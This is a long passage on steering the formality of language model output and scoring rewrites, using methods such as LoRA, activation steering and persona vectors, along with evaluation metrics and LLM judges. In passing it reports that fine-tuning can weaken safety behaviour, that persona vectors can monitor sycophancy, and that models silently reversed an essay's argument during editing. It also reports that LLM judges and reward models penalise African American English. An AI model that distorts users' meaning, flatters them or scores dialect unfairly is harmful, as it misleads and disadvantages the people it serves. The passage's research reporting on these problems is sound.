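A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The company could keep one small file for customer letters and another for its staff newsletter, and load whichever it needs. The same technique can train a model on one author's works.

Add-on weights still need good training examples. If every polite letter in the training set is about car insurance, the model may bring up cars when a customer asks about a burst pipe. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) cites earlier research showing that further training can also accidentally override a model's safety behavior. The company should therefore test whether the model still refuses harmful requests, as well as whether it now writes *Sie*.

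### Guiding the choice of words with a classifier

A classifier can also steer a model while it writes, with no change to the model's weights. At each step, the model gives every possible next word *w* a probability, and the classifier estimates how likely the text would be to count as formal if *w* came next. The program multiplies the two:

*P*(*w* | text, formal) ∝ *P*(*w* | text) × *P*(formal | text + *w*)*ᵏ*

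The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". When *k* = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given new evidence. A higher *k* gives the classifier more influence.

Suppose the text so far is "Could you send me the sales". The model gives "numbers" a probability of 0.5 and "figures" 0.3. The classifier gives the sentence a 0.5 probability of being formal if the next word is "numbers" and 0.9 if it is "figures". The products are 0.25 for "numbers" and 0.27 for "figures", so the two words are now almost equally likely. With *k* = 2, the products are 0.125 and 0.243, and "figures" is nearly twice as likely as "numbers".

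This method lets one classifier guide any model that reveals its probabilities and splits text into words in a compatible way, but it is slow. If the program checks 50 candidates for each of 200 words, the classifier scores 10,000 unfinished texts to produce one short letter. Those scores may also be inaccurate, because most classifiers learn from complete sentences. With a high *k*, as in classifier-guided training, the model can produce a string of stiff phrases that scores well without answering the customer.

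A simpler alternative is to generate several complete drafts and use the classifier to reject those in the wrong register. Xu and colleagues did this as a last step, removing candidates with the wrong formality and keeping the one to which their rewriting model assigned the highest probability. This works with any chatbot, since it requires only the finished texts. Filtering can't help if the model never produces the right register, but if 20% of its drafts are right and the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

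Before choosing each word, the Plug and Play Language Model (Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues, 2020) changes a language model's internal state in the direction that raises a classifier's score. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a forerunner of activation steering.

### Activation steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. The model that Konen and colleagues used, Alpaca-7B, has 4,096 of these per word fragment at each layer. Activation steering assumes that a style corresponds roughly to a direction in this space of numbers. To find the direction, a researcher runs formal and informal texts through the model, averages the activations for each group at some layer, and subtracts:

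*v* = average(formal) − average(informal)

While the model writes, a program adds a multiple of *v* to the activations *h* at that layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *a* · *v*

The multiplier *a* sets the strength. A negative *a* pushes toward the informal style.

Imagine a model with only two numbers per word. Two formal texts have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), so their average is (5, 2). Two informal texts have (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). The style vector is *v* = (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1). Now the model is about to write a casual word, with *h* = (2, 2):

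- With *a* = 0.5, *h*′ is (3.5, 1.5), about halfway to the formal texts.
- With *a* = 1, *h*′ is (5, 1), close to the formal average.
- With *a* = 10, *h*′ is (32, −8), which is unlike any of the four texts, formal or informal.

The later layers were trained on activations in the ordinary range, so they may produce nonsense when they receive (32, −8). Konen and colleagues saw this happen when they steered a model strongly toward sadness and asked it to describe a fictional character. The model wrote about an elderly woman "with a sadly sadly sadly sadly sadly".

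### Style vectors and persona vectors

Turner and colleagues obtained their vectors from pairs of opposite prompts, such as "love" and "hate". Konen and colleagues averaged the activations recorded over whole collections of labelled texts, which let them calculate vectors for broader styles. They used restaurant reviews for positive and negative sentiment, Reddit comments for emotions, and Shakespeare with modern translations for writing style. They also tried an older method, which trains a separate vector to reproduce each example sentence and then averages the vectors. This took 100 to 150 hours per dataset, even with only short sentences. Recording activations took at most 8 hours and had a stronger effect on the output.

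The vectors had little effect on answers to factual questions. For example, a model gives much the same answer about who painted the *Mona Lisa* with or without a "joy" vector. The vectors clearly changed answers to more open questions. When asked to define happiness, the model steered toward Shakespeare's style wrote that the soul "is freed from the bondage of sorrow, mischievous fancies, and unworthy thoughts".

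Style vectors can also carry the topic of the texts they came from. When Konen and colleagues asked a model about a typical family's day in 1980 and applied the "positive" vector from restaurant reviews, the answer was mostly about breakfast, lunch and dinner. A formality vector calculated from contracts and chat messages would probably have the same problem, and might add contract topics, such as landlords, to unrelated text. GYAFC's pairs would be a safer source because both halves of each pair cover the same topic.

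The persona vector method reduces this problem by having the model write its own examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains how researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from a description of a personality trait. Heyman and Vandeputte describe the steps of this procedure, which comes from Runjin Chen and colleagues. A program generates five instructions that encourage the trait, five that encourage its opposite, and 20 questions. The model answers every question ten times under each instruction, producing 1,000 answers for the trait and 1,000 for its opposite. An AI judge removes answers that are incoherent or don't show the right trait, and the program then averages and subtracts as before. Because the questions are the same in both sets, the topics largely cancel out. The insurance company could use the same procedure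 with instructions to write formally and informally.

Researchers can also use a persona vector to monitor a model without steering it. They measure how far the model's activations point along the vector, which can reveal, for example, whether the model is becoming more sycophantic.

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers notice the effect of steering in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a version of Llama 3 toward six emotions at eight strengths, and 190 people rated the texts from 0 to 7. The average rating for fear rose from 0.85 without steering to 4.80 at the highest strength, *a* = 0.35. Disgust rose slightly more, from 0.75 to 4.86, while surprise did not increase. Steering toward anger also made the texts seem more disgusted and sad, but an automatic classifier only partly detected this. Beyond about *a* =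 0.15, the texts became harder to understand.

The right multiplier depends on the model, the layers and the style, so anyone using the method has to find it by experiment. Diallo and colleagues added vectors at every layer, whereas Konen and colleagues changed only three layers and used values between 0.8 and 1.6 in most of their examples. Diallo and colleagues also tested only emotions. Readers would plausibly notice formality too, but formality affects grammar and vocabulary in ways that fear does not.

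### Activation steering compared with prompting

In 2024, Konen and colleagues found that asking Alpaca-7B to answer "in a positive manner" barely changed the sentiment of its answers, while using a style vector changed it more. Alpaca was bad at following instructions by current standards, and most later comparisons have been less favorable to simple vectors.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, training and several kinds of activation steering on two small Gemma models. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the requested concept, whether it addressed the user's request, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Prompting did best, followed by training. For one layer of the larger model, Heyman and Vandeputte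 list scores of 1.08 for prompting, 0.60 for training with LoRA and 0.32 for steering with a difference of averages.

*AxBench* also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into thousands of separate features. A researcher can look for a feature that corresponds to a concept and strengthen it. Wu and colleagues found this method uncompetitive. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the comparison was partly unfair because the features were poorly labelled. With better feature selection and labelling, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's score, but LoRA scored below prompting.

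Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested activation steering on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 behaviors. As they increased the steering multiplier, the requested trait generally became stronger at first and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Steering was slightly better than prompting at expressing personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100), but coherence averaged 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Some of that gap may come from multipliers that were too large. Among the formatting behaviors, double spacing worked well, but writing in capital letters often did not.

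Heyman and Vandeputte suggest why simple vectors do so poorly. They found that a prompt changes a model's activations a lot at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary activation steering pushes equally hard at every word. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes activation steering as state-feedback control, like a thermostat that responds to the temperature of a room. That description doesn't seem to fit the simple formula, which adds the same vector whatever the current state is. In the two-number example, a word already at the formal average of (5, 2) still gets pushed to (8, 1).

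Their method calculates a separate strength for each word from its activations:

*h*′ = *h* + *a* · max(0, *w*·*h* + *b*) · *v*

Training finds the values of *w*, *b* and *v* that best reproduce the effect of a successful prompt. For instance, with *w* = (−⅓, 0) and *b* = 5/3, the casual word at (2, 2) gets the full push and the formal word at (5, 2) gets none.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on three undesirable traits, including sycophancy, and compared methods at the same level of coherence. On Llama 3.1 8B, a difference of averages scored 30 out of 100, while prompting and their method, applied at all layers, both scored 96. Their method scored higher than prompting on Llama 3.2 3B (92.5 against 91.5) and Qwen2.5 7B (83.9 against 71.6). Training a constant vector at every layer did nearly as well, so much of the improvement seems to come from training and using all the layers. Since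 the method learns from successful prompts, it is unlikely to help with a register that no prompt can produce.

Prompting and activation steering can work together. On a test of formatting instructions, combining the prompt with a trained steering vector raised Mistral 7B's success rate from 62% to 86%, but its coherence fell from 82 to 76. Gemma-2-9B's success rate rose from 86% to 93%, and its coherence barely changed, from 94.8 to 94.6.

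These comparisons used small models and mostly tested personality traits, formatting and topics, so they are indirect evidence about formality and politeness. Still, it makes sense to start with a prompt, which takes less work and usually produces more coherent text, and to add activation steering only if the prompt is not enough or the user needs finer control.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method to try first | What to check |
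|---|---|---|
| One email in a chat window | An instruction that names the reader and the occasion | Whether the facts and the request are unchanged |
| A sample of the style, but no description of it | Register analysis, in the contrastive version if the sample is only slightly more formal | Words or facts copied from the sample |
| Translations that must always use *Sie* | A model trained with style tags | Sentences with no form of address |
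| Thousands of similar letters and about 1,000 good rewrites | Add-on weights trained on the pairs, with unpaired text if rewrites are scarce | Topics from the training letters, and weaker safety behavior |
| A reliable classifier and a model that sometimes gets the register right | Several drafts, filtered by the classifier | Stock phrases that score well but say little |
| A model whose activations are accessible, and a need for a sliding scale | A prompt plus activation steering | Coherence at each strength |

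## Scoring a rewritten text

Whichever steering method the insurance company chooses, it has to check the letters that come out. Suppose an employee drafts this reply to a customer and asks a model for a formal version:

"Sorry, we can't pay for the burst pipe, your policy ran out on 3 May."

Researchers usually apply three tests to a rewrite. Style strength is how clearly it shows the requested style, meaning preservation is how fully it keeps what the original said, and fluency is how natural and grammatical it is. A rewrite can pass two of the tests and fail the other:

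| Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|
| "We regret that we cannot pay for the burst pipe because your policy expired on 3 May." | Passes all three |
| "Sorry, we can't pay for the burst pipe, your policy ran out on 3 May." | Fails on style, because nothing has changed |
| "We regret that we cannot pay for the burst pipe at present." | Fails on meaning, because it drops the reason and hints at a later payment |
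| "We regret cannot payment of pipe burst, policy expiry being 3 May." | Fails on fluency |

### Ratings by people

Most researchers treat human ratings as the standard for judging automatic scores. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical set of scales for rating formality rewrites. Raters score style from −3 to 3 on Rao and Tetreault's scale, similarity of meaning from 1 (completely dissimilar) to 6 (completely equivalent), and fluency from 1 to 5.

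Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, combined meaning and fluency in a single three-point scale: 0 for a sentence that is not a paraphrase, 1 for an ungrammatical paraphrase and 2 for a grammatical one. Raters judged fewer than a quarter of the formality rewrites from two leading systems of the time to be paraphrases. Krishna and colleagues did not ask these raters about style, because untrained people may not know what the target style looks like.

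Human ratings cost money and take time, so developers mostly rely on automatic scores. These scores can rank the wrong system first. Briakou and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on formality transfer. In the papers that used both kinds of evaluation, human ratings and automatic scores differed on which system was best 40% of the time.

### Classifiers and the definition of "formal"

The usual automatic test of style is a classifier trained on GYAFC, and the score is the percentage of rewrites it labels formal. This percentage depends heavily on what the classifier learned to count as formal, as Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) show in *Casual as an Anchor*. They ran such a classifier on the formal half of GYAFC, and it labeled 91.1% of the sentences formal. When they gave GPT-4o a stricter definition of formality and a sample of 1,000 of the same sentences, it labeled only 9.8% formal and the rest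 informal or casual.

That fits the lukewarm ratings people gave GYAFC's human rewrites, but the strict definition is debatable too. Yu and colleagues describe formal writing as using hedges such as "it appears that", passive verbs, and nouns in place of verbs. Their example of a formal sentence is "It appears that an unexpected event occurred, the nature of which remains unclear." Yet many contracts are formal and contain no hedges. An insurance company using this definition might train its model to write "It appears that your policy may have expired", which is more formal by the definition but much less useful to the customer.

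A two-way classifier also doesn't measure degrees of formality. Two-label corpora have the same limitation. Briakou and colleagues therefore recommend using a model trained to predict graded human ratings instead of a two-way classifier.

### Why word overlap misleads

Researchers have most often used BLEU, a score from machine translation, to measure automatically how well a rewritten text keeps its meaning. BLEU measures how much of the text's wording matches a human rewrite (the reference). It suits style transfer badly because the task is to change words, and there are many good ways to change them.

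Take "We regret that we cannot pay for the burst pipe because your policy expired on 3 May" as the reference. The table shows a simplified overlap score, the share of each rewrite's words that also appear in the reference:

| Rewrite | Overlap | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| "We regret that we cannot pay for the burst pipe because your policy expired on 3 March." | 16 of 17 words (94%) | Wrong date |
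| "Sorry, we can't pay for the burst pipe, your policy ran out on 3 May." | 11 of 15 words (73%) | Unchanged copy |
| "Unfortunately, your insurance ended on 3 May, so it does not cover the burst pipe." | 7 of 15 words (47%) | Good |

The good rewrite ranks last. Comparing each rewrite with the original instead of a human-written reference removes the need for human rewriters, but it gives the unchanged copy a perfect score.

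Other scores compare embeddings that represent a text's meaning instead of its writing style. Cosine similarity compares one embedding per sentence, while BERTScore matches the embeddings of individual words. With these scores, "ended" and "expired" can count as close in meaning. But the scores don't show whether a difference comes from the requested style or from a mistake.

### Fluency

The traditional fluency score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. But a strange sentence made of common words can have a low perplexity, while a correct sentence with a rare surname can have a high one. Krishna and colleagues therefore used a classifier trained on sentences that people had marked as grammatical or not. This is sensible for formal text, but in casual text the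 classifier may penalize fragments and informal spellings that the user requested, so a fluency score needs to account for the target style too.

### The joint score

A developer comparing two systems usually wants a single score for each. Averaging each test over all the texts and then combining the averages can give a high score to a system that never produces a good rewrite.

Suppose a system produces ten fluent rewrites. Five have the right style but lose the meaning, and the other five are unchanged copies, which keep the meaning but have the wrong style. If each rewrite scores 0 or 1 for style, meaning and fluency, the averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The geometric mean of these averages (the cube root of their product) is 0.63, which looks fairly good even though no rewrite has the right style and keeps the meaning.

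Krishna and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the scores for each text before averaging:

*J* = (1/*N*) Σ style(*x*) × meaning(*x*) × fluency(*x*)

*N* is the number of texts and *x* is one of them. In the example, each of the first five rewrites scores 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 and each copy scores 0 × 1 × 1 = 0, so the joint score is 0.

They tested this with a deliberately useless system that copied some sentences and replaced the others with random formal sentences from GYAFC. All scores in the table are out of 100:

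| System | Combined averages | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| Subramanian and colleagues' system (2019) | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| He and colleagues' system (2020) | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| Human references | 94.2 | 83.8 |

On the combined averages, the useless system narrowly beat two serious ones. The joint score puts it well behind them.

The joint score hides some differences that matter. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the letters are perfect and half are useless, or that every letter has lost half its meaning. The company could still use the first system if staff discarded the bad letters, but probably not the second, so it should look at the three separate scores as well. If the meaning score is wrong, multiplying it by the other two will not correct it.

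### A harder test of meaning scores

Similarity scores seem logically wrong for style transfer, yet they had often agreed reasonably well with human ratings of meaning. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) investigated why in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (also known as *Mind the Style Gap*). They suspected that the existing test data was too easy because its successful rewrites probably also happened to stay close to the original wording.

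They built a test set of 500 rewrites in which closeness and accuracy pull apart. Each original sentence has two rewrites. One changes the style a lot and is meant to keep the content. The other changes the style less and stays closer to the original wording, but contains a deliberate error, such as a swapped, missing or invented detail. For "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", with the aim of sounding more positive, the pair is:

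- "The Great Presidents of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch."
- "The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady."

Pauli and colleagues wrote 100 of the rewrites by hand and generated 400 with GPT-4o-mini. The set covers six tasks, including making impolite emails polite and informal sentences formal. Three people rated every rewrite for style and content on five-point scales.

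The table gives the correlation between each meaning score and the human ratings. A negative number means worse rewrites tend to score higher. The "Older data" column gives the average correlation across five existing datasets of rewrites by automatic systems.

| Meaning score | Older data | New test set | New set, politeness | New set, formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, against the original | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
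| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BLEURT, trained on human ratings | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Pauli and colleagues' method | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 70B as a judge | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

BERTScore performed best on average on the older data but was nearly useless on the new set. Llama 3 did well on both because its prompt named the requested style, so it could take that style into account. Pauli and colleagues recommend that any measure of meaning preservation do the same.

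Their own method does so with a smaller model. For each word *i* of a rewrite, the model calculates how probable the word would be under three instructions: rewrite the original in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The score uses the highest of the three:

*C* = (1/*n*) Σ log max(*p*style, *p*paraphrase, *p*repeat)

*n* is the number of words. In the letter about the burst pipe, "regret" is plausible under the instruction to be formal, and "May" is plausible under the instruction to repeat. "March" is unlikely under all three instructions. If its highest probability under any of them is 0.001, it contributes −6.9 to the sum, while a word with a probability of 0.9 contributes only −0.1.

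The new test set is deliberately biased against similarity scores, because its inaccurate rewrites stay closer to the original than its accurate ones. It shows that these scores can fail badly, but not how often they fail on ordinary rewrites. A company can't know in advance which kind of rewrite its model will produce, so a score that works on both kinds is safer.

### Language models as judges

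A language model judge reads the original, the rewrite and a description of the task, then rates the rewrite. How closely its ratings match people's depends on the model. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of rewrites that changed a text's sentiment or removed abuse. For English sentiment, GPT-4's style ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's, against 0.51 for a trained classifier and 0.16 for Llama 3.1 8B. For how well the rewrite kept the original meaning, GPT-4's correlation was only 0.42, below the 0.54 of cosine similarity. This seems to conflict with Pauli and colleagues' results, but the data here consisted of ordinary system outputs, on which similarity scores tend to do well.

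*BabelJudge* (2026) lists other weaknesses of judges that earlier research had found: they favor whichever answer comes first, longer answers, and answers from their own model family, and they are less reliable in languages with less training data. Judges may do better on narrow questions. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label uses of ambiguous words such as "fire" as slang or literal, and its precision (the share of labels that were correct) was at least 0.92 in English, Hebrew and Russian. Rating the formality of a whole letter is a different task, so the German insurer should still test its judge on German letters.

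Judges can also overlook small changes that matter. If a letter says "We usually pay within 14 days" and the rewrite says "We always pay within 14 days", the company has made a promise. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested changes of this kind in 80 passages. One version of each passage differed from the original only in the planted change, such as "exactly 1.5 percent" for "roughly 1.5 percent". In another version, a model had also reworded all the surrounding sentences. Four judges decided whether each version kept the original's meaning. Every approval was a mistake, because both versions contained the planted change.

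| Judge | Approved the change alone | Approved it in a full rewrite | Approved the full rewrite, using a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

The same error was much easier to miss when the text also contained other changes, as a style rewrite does. In one case DeepSeek identified that "often" had become "always", called the change minor, and approved the text. Mistakes fell greatly with the checklist, which required the judge to check facts, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causes, and to reject any change in certainty.

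A stricter judge may also reject good rewrites. To check for this, Kaliutau included harmless versions that changed only a heading, and GLM with the checklist still rejected 8 of 77. Nobody knows how many good full rewrites the checklist would reject, so a team would need to measure this on its own texts.

### Changes of meaning during AI editing

Testing a judge with deliberate errors shows what it can miss, but not how often models make such errors. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examines how models change real essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars and revised them after receiving an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'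 own.

The models made larger changes than the students, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' changes varied in direction. When making general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, while the students typically changed any part of speech by less than 5%. Fewer pronouns and more adjectives would raise a text's score on Heylighen and Dewaele's formula, so the models made the essays more formal without being asked. Instructions to preserve the writer's voice may only partly help. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal stories, such instructions made the changes about a third smaller but did not change their direction.

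Some edits changed the argument. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Asked to revise the essay for grammar, Claude reversed the comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped "perhaps", saying that America "is not ready" until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The result contradicts itself, but a reader who checked only the grammar would probably not notice.

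The overall measurements are harder to interpret. Abdulhai and colleagues measured change in meaning by how far each essay's embedding moved. Style can also move an embedding, as Pauli and colleagues' results for cosine similarity suggest, so part of the shift may reflect new wording for the same ideas. The shift also depends on the prompt. The condition labeled "minimal" asked the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which few editors would consider a minimal edit. When GPT-5 mini corrected grammar without seeing the expert's comments, the essays moved by 0.013 on one measure, compared with 0.042 when it saw them. The comments also covered claims and evidence, so a model that changed the content may have been following them.

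In an experiment from the same paper, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them were randomly given access to GPT-4o-mini. Among those who used it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without access. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them. But participants chose how heavily to use the model, and people without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. So the experiment is weaker evidence that the model changed anyone's position than the random assignment might suggest.

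### How a formality judge can penalize a dialect

A scoring system can be accurate on average and still be unfair to some writers. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 15 short self-introductions in both Standard American English and African American English, with the same content. He asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about them, including whether the writer used a professional tone.

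All 19 models rated the tone as professional less often for the African American English versions than for the standard versions. The rate was 77.4 percentage points lower on average, and the gaps for individual models ranged from 14.5 to 98.8 points. Llama 4 Maverick rated the tone as professional 93.7% of the time for the standard versions and never for the African American English versions. All 19 models were also less likely to rate the writer of the African American English versions as educated or worth hiring. In a separate set of 20 message pairs, 18 of the 19 models rated the African American English versions as more toxic.

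Törnberg constructed the texts by applying up to nine grammatical features wherever they fit, so they may be denser in dialect than most people's writing. With only 15 pairs, the size of the gap is uncertain, but 19 models from nine organizations showed a gap in the same direction, which is hard to dismiss. Similarly, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that all ten models it tested penalized African American English in judgments related to housing.

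A judge that lowers the score for every dialect feature is a poor measure of register, because it measures how close the text is to Standard English. Speakers of African American English can write carefully or casually, and politely or rudely, within the variety, so such a judge can score a careful letter in dialect below a sloppy one in Standard English. The common definition of formality invites this mistake because it includes "standard usage". The scores may still predict how a prejudiced reader would react, since many employers do expect Standard English.

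The penalty can enter through all three tests:

- **Style.** Workers who rewrite forum posts formally tend to replace "ain't" and double negatives. A classifier trained on their rewrites can learn that these features are informal in any context.
- **Fluency.** A grammar classifier trained on Standard English may treat correct African American English as broken. If a dialect letter gets 0.4 for style and 0.5 for fluency where its standard version gets 0.9 and 1, its joint score is 0.2 instead of 0.9, even with perfect meaning preservation.
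- **Meaning.** In African American English, "He be working late" means that he regularly works late. A judge that doesn't know this may approve "He is working late tonight" as a correction.

These scores also influence what models write. Developers use reward models, which score possible answers during training, to teach a chatbot what people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English and steered conversations toward the standard variety, even when the user wrote in dialect. Their scores also matched human preferences 4% less often, on average, for the dialect texts.

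Human raters can have the same bias, so their ratings do not automatically correct it, but better instructions can help. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which people were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive after learning its likely dialect.

### A scoring procedure

A team could evaluate its rewriting system as follows:

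1. **Define the target.** Write a short description of the style, with examples at each level. Keep formality and politeness separate, and state whether the target requires Standard English. If it doesn't, tell the judges not to lower the score for dialect.
2. **Build a test set.** Collect perhaps 200 typical texts and their rewrites. Add traps with known answers: unchanged copies, wrong dates, "usually" changed to "always", and good rewrites with very different wording.
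3. **Have people rate a sample.** Ask at least three people to rate each text. Those who rate style should see only the rewrite, so that they don't reward it just for being more formal than a sloppy original. Those who rate meaning need both texts.
4. **Choose and test a judge.** Use a strong model, preferably from a different family than the one that writes. Tell it the requested style and give it a checklist for meaning. Compare its ratings with people's in each language, and count how many traps it misses and how many good rewrites it rejects. If it compares two rewrites, run it again with the order reversed.
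5. **Calculate the joint score.** Convert every rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply the three for each text before averaging. A style rating of 4 out of 5 becomes (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, and a meaning rating of 5 out of 6 becomes (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.8. If the fluency is perfect, the joint score for that text is 0.75 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. Give any text with a wrong amount, date or decision a 0 for meaning, however good the rest is.
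6. **Report the parts.** Publish the three averages next to the joint score, along with the share of texts that scored 0. Include a measure of how much the wording changed, as *perturber* (2026) does, because a high meaning score is easy to get by changing almost nothing.
7. **Check for dialect bias.** Ask speakers of the relevant dialects to write matched pairs of texts with the same content and the same level of care. If the judge consistently gives one version a lower score, revise the instructions or replace the judge before using its scores to select or train anything.
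8. **Read the failures.** Have staff read the lowest-scoring texts and a random sample of the others, and repeat the whole evaluation whenever the writing model or the judge changes.

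## How reliably models produce the register requested

Once the insurance company can score a letter, it can check whether its style setting works every time. One good letter is not enough evidence, because the next customer may write in slang or in distress, and a clerk may want a letter that is only slightly more formal, or both formal and warm.

### Formality on a scale from 0 to 1

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, use three terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer machines, to describe what a user can get out of a model:

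- A level of formality is reachable from a given start to the conversation if some request makes the model produce it.
- A model is controllable over a range of levels if every level in the range is reachable from every start. (Cheng and colleagues settled for 90% of starts.)
- A model is calibrated if the level it produces is close to the level the user requested.

If a model writes at 0.6 when the user asks for 0.3, and at 0.3 when the user asks for 0.1, a user who wants 0.3 has to know to ask for 0.1.

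Cheng and colleagues asked three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B (3 to 4 billion weights each), for stories at random formality levels between 0 and 1. A classifier scored each story. If the score was off, the researchers used the next message to tell the model whether the story was too formal or too informal, and to give it the requested and actual levels. This went on for five turns. A story counted as reaching a level if its score was within 0.1 of it.

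A level that never turns up might be out of reach, or the researchers might have stopped too soon. If a level appears in at least a share *p* of stories, the chance that *m* stories all miss it is at most (1 − *p*)*ᵐ*. With *N* levels, the chance of missing any of them is at most

*N*(1 − *p*)*ᵐ*

With 10 levels, a share of 5% and 104 stories, this is 10 × 0.95¹⁰⁴, or just under 5%. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to commercial models as well as open ones.

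Without examples, none of the three models could produce text across the whole formality scale within five turns, and all of them leaned formal. With five examples in the opening request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could cover the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered more of the scale in one turn with examples than in five turns without them. Feedback helped SmolLM3-3B more than examples did.

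Feedback also often made the models overshoot the level the user wanted, even though they had information about both that level and the one they had produced. A clerk who clicks "more formal" on a chatty email may therefore get a version that is far too formal.

Cheng and colleagues then compared Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, again without examples. Larger models covered more of the formality scale, but their calibration improved little beyond 4 billion parameters. The 14B model's formality rose and fell with the level requested, but it missed that level by about 0.25 on average. This is somewhat better than choosing levels at random, which would give an average error of 0.33, but about the same as always writing at 0.5.

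With five examples and five turns, Qwen3-4B had a typical error of only 0.09. The test without examples partly measures how well a model guesses the classifier's scale, because the prompt doesn't show what kind of text scores 0.3. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for a string of a certain length, so numerical targets themselves were not the problem.

### Larger models and side effects

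Cheng and colleagues did not test any frontier models, the most capable available. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) included larger models, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked the models to rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, plot summaries and passages from novels, and measured formality, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request asked for changes to three of these qualities, using words such as "slightly" or "much", and left the fourth alone.

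The scores separate two kinds of error: miscalibration, which is too much or too little of the requested change, and side effects, which are changes nobody requested. Suppose reading difficulty and formality are each measured from 0 to 1, and a user wants a text that is harder to read by 0.4 but equally formal. If the model makes it harder by 0.3 and also more formal by 0.3, the shortfall of 0.1 in difficulty is miscalibration and the added formality is a side effect.

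- The rewrite falls 0.1 short of the requested 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.
- The text has moved √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42 in total, and 0.3 of that is unwanted formality, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71.
- The steering error is the remaining distance to the target, √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.

Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median side-effect score, 0.72, so even the best model did about as badly on side effects as the one in this example. The median steering error was 0.43 for GPT-4.1 and 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.77 for random levels. Larger models were better calibrated but had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones.

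When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B only for harder text, it tended to write more formally too. It was also less accurate when asked to change difficulty and formality in opposite directions (median error 0.54) than in the same direction (0.40). A request for a difficult but chatty blog post is therefore more likely to give a disappointing result than a request for a difficult and formal legal brief.

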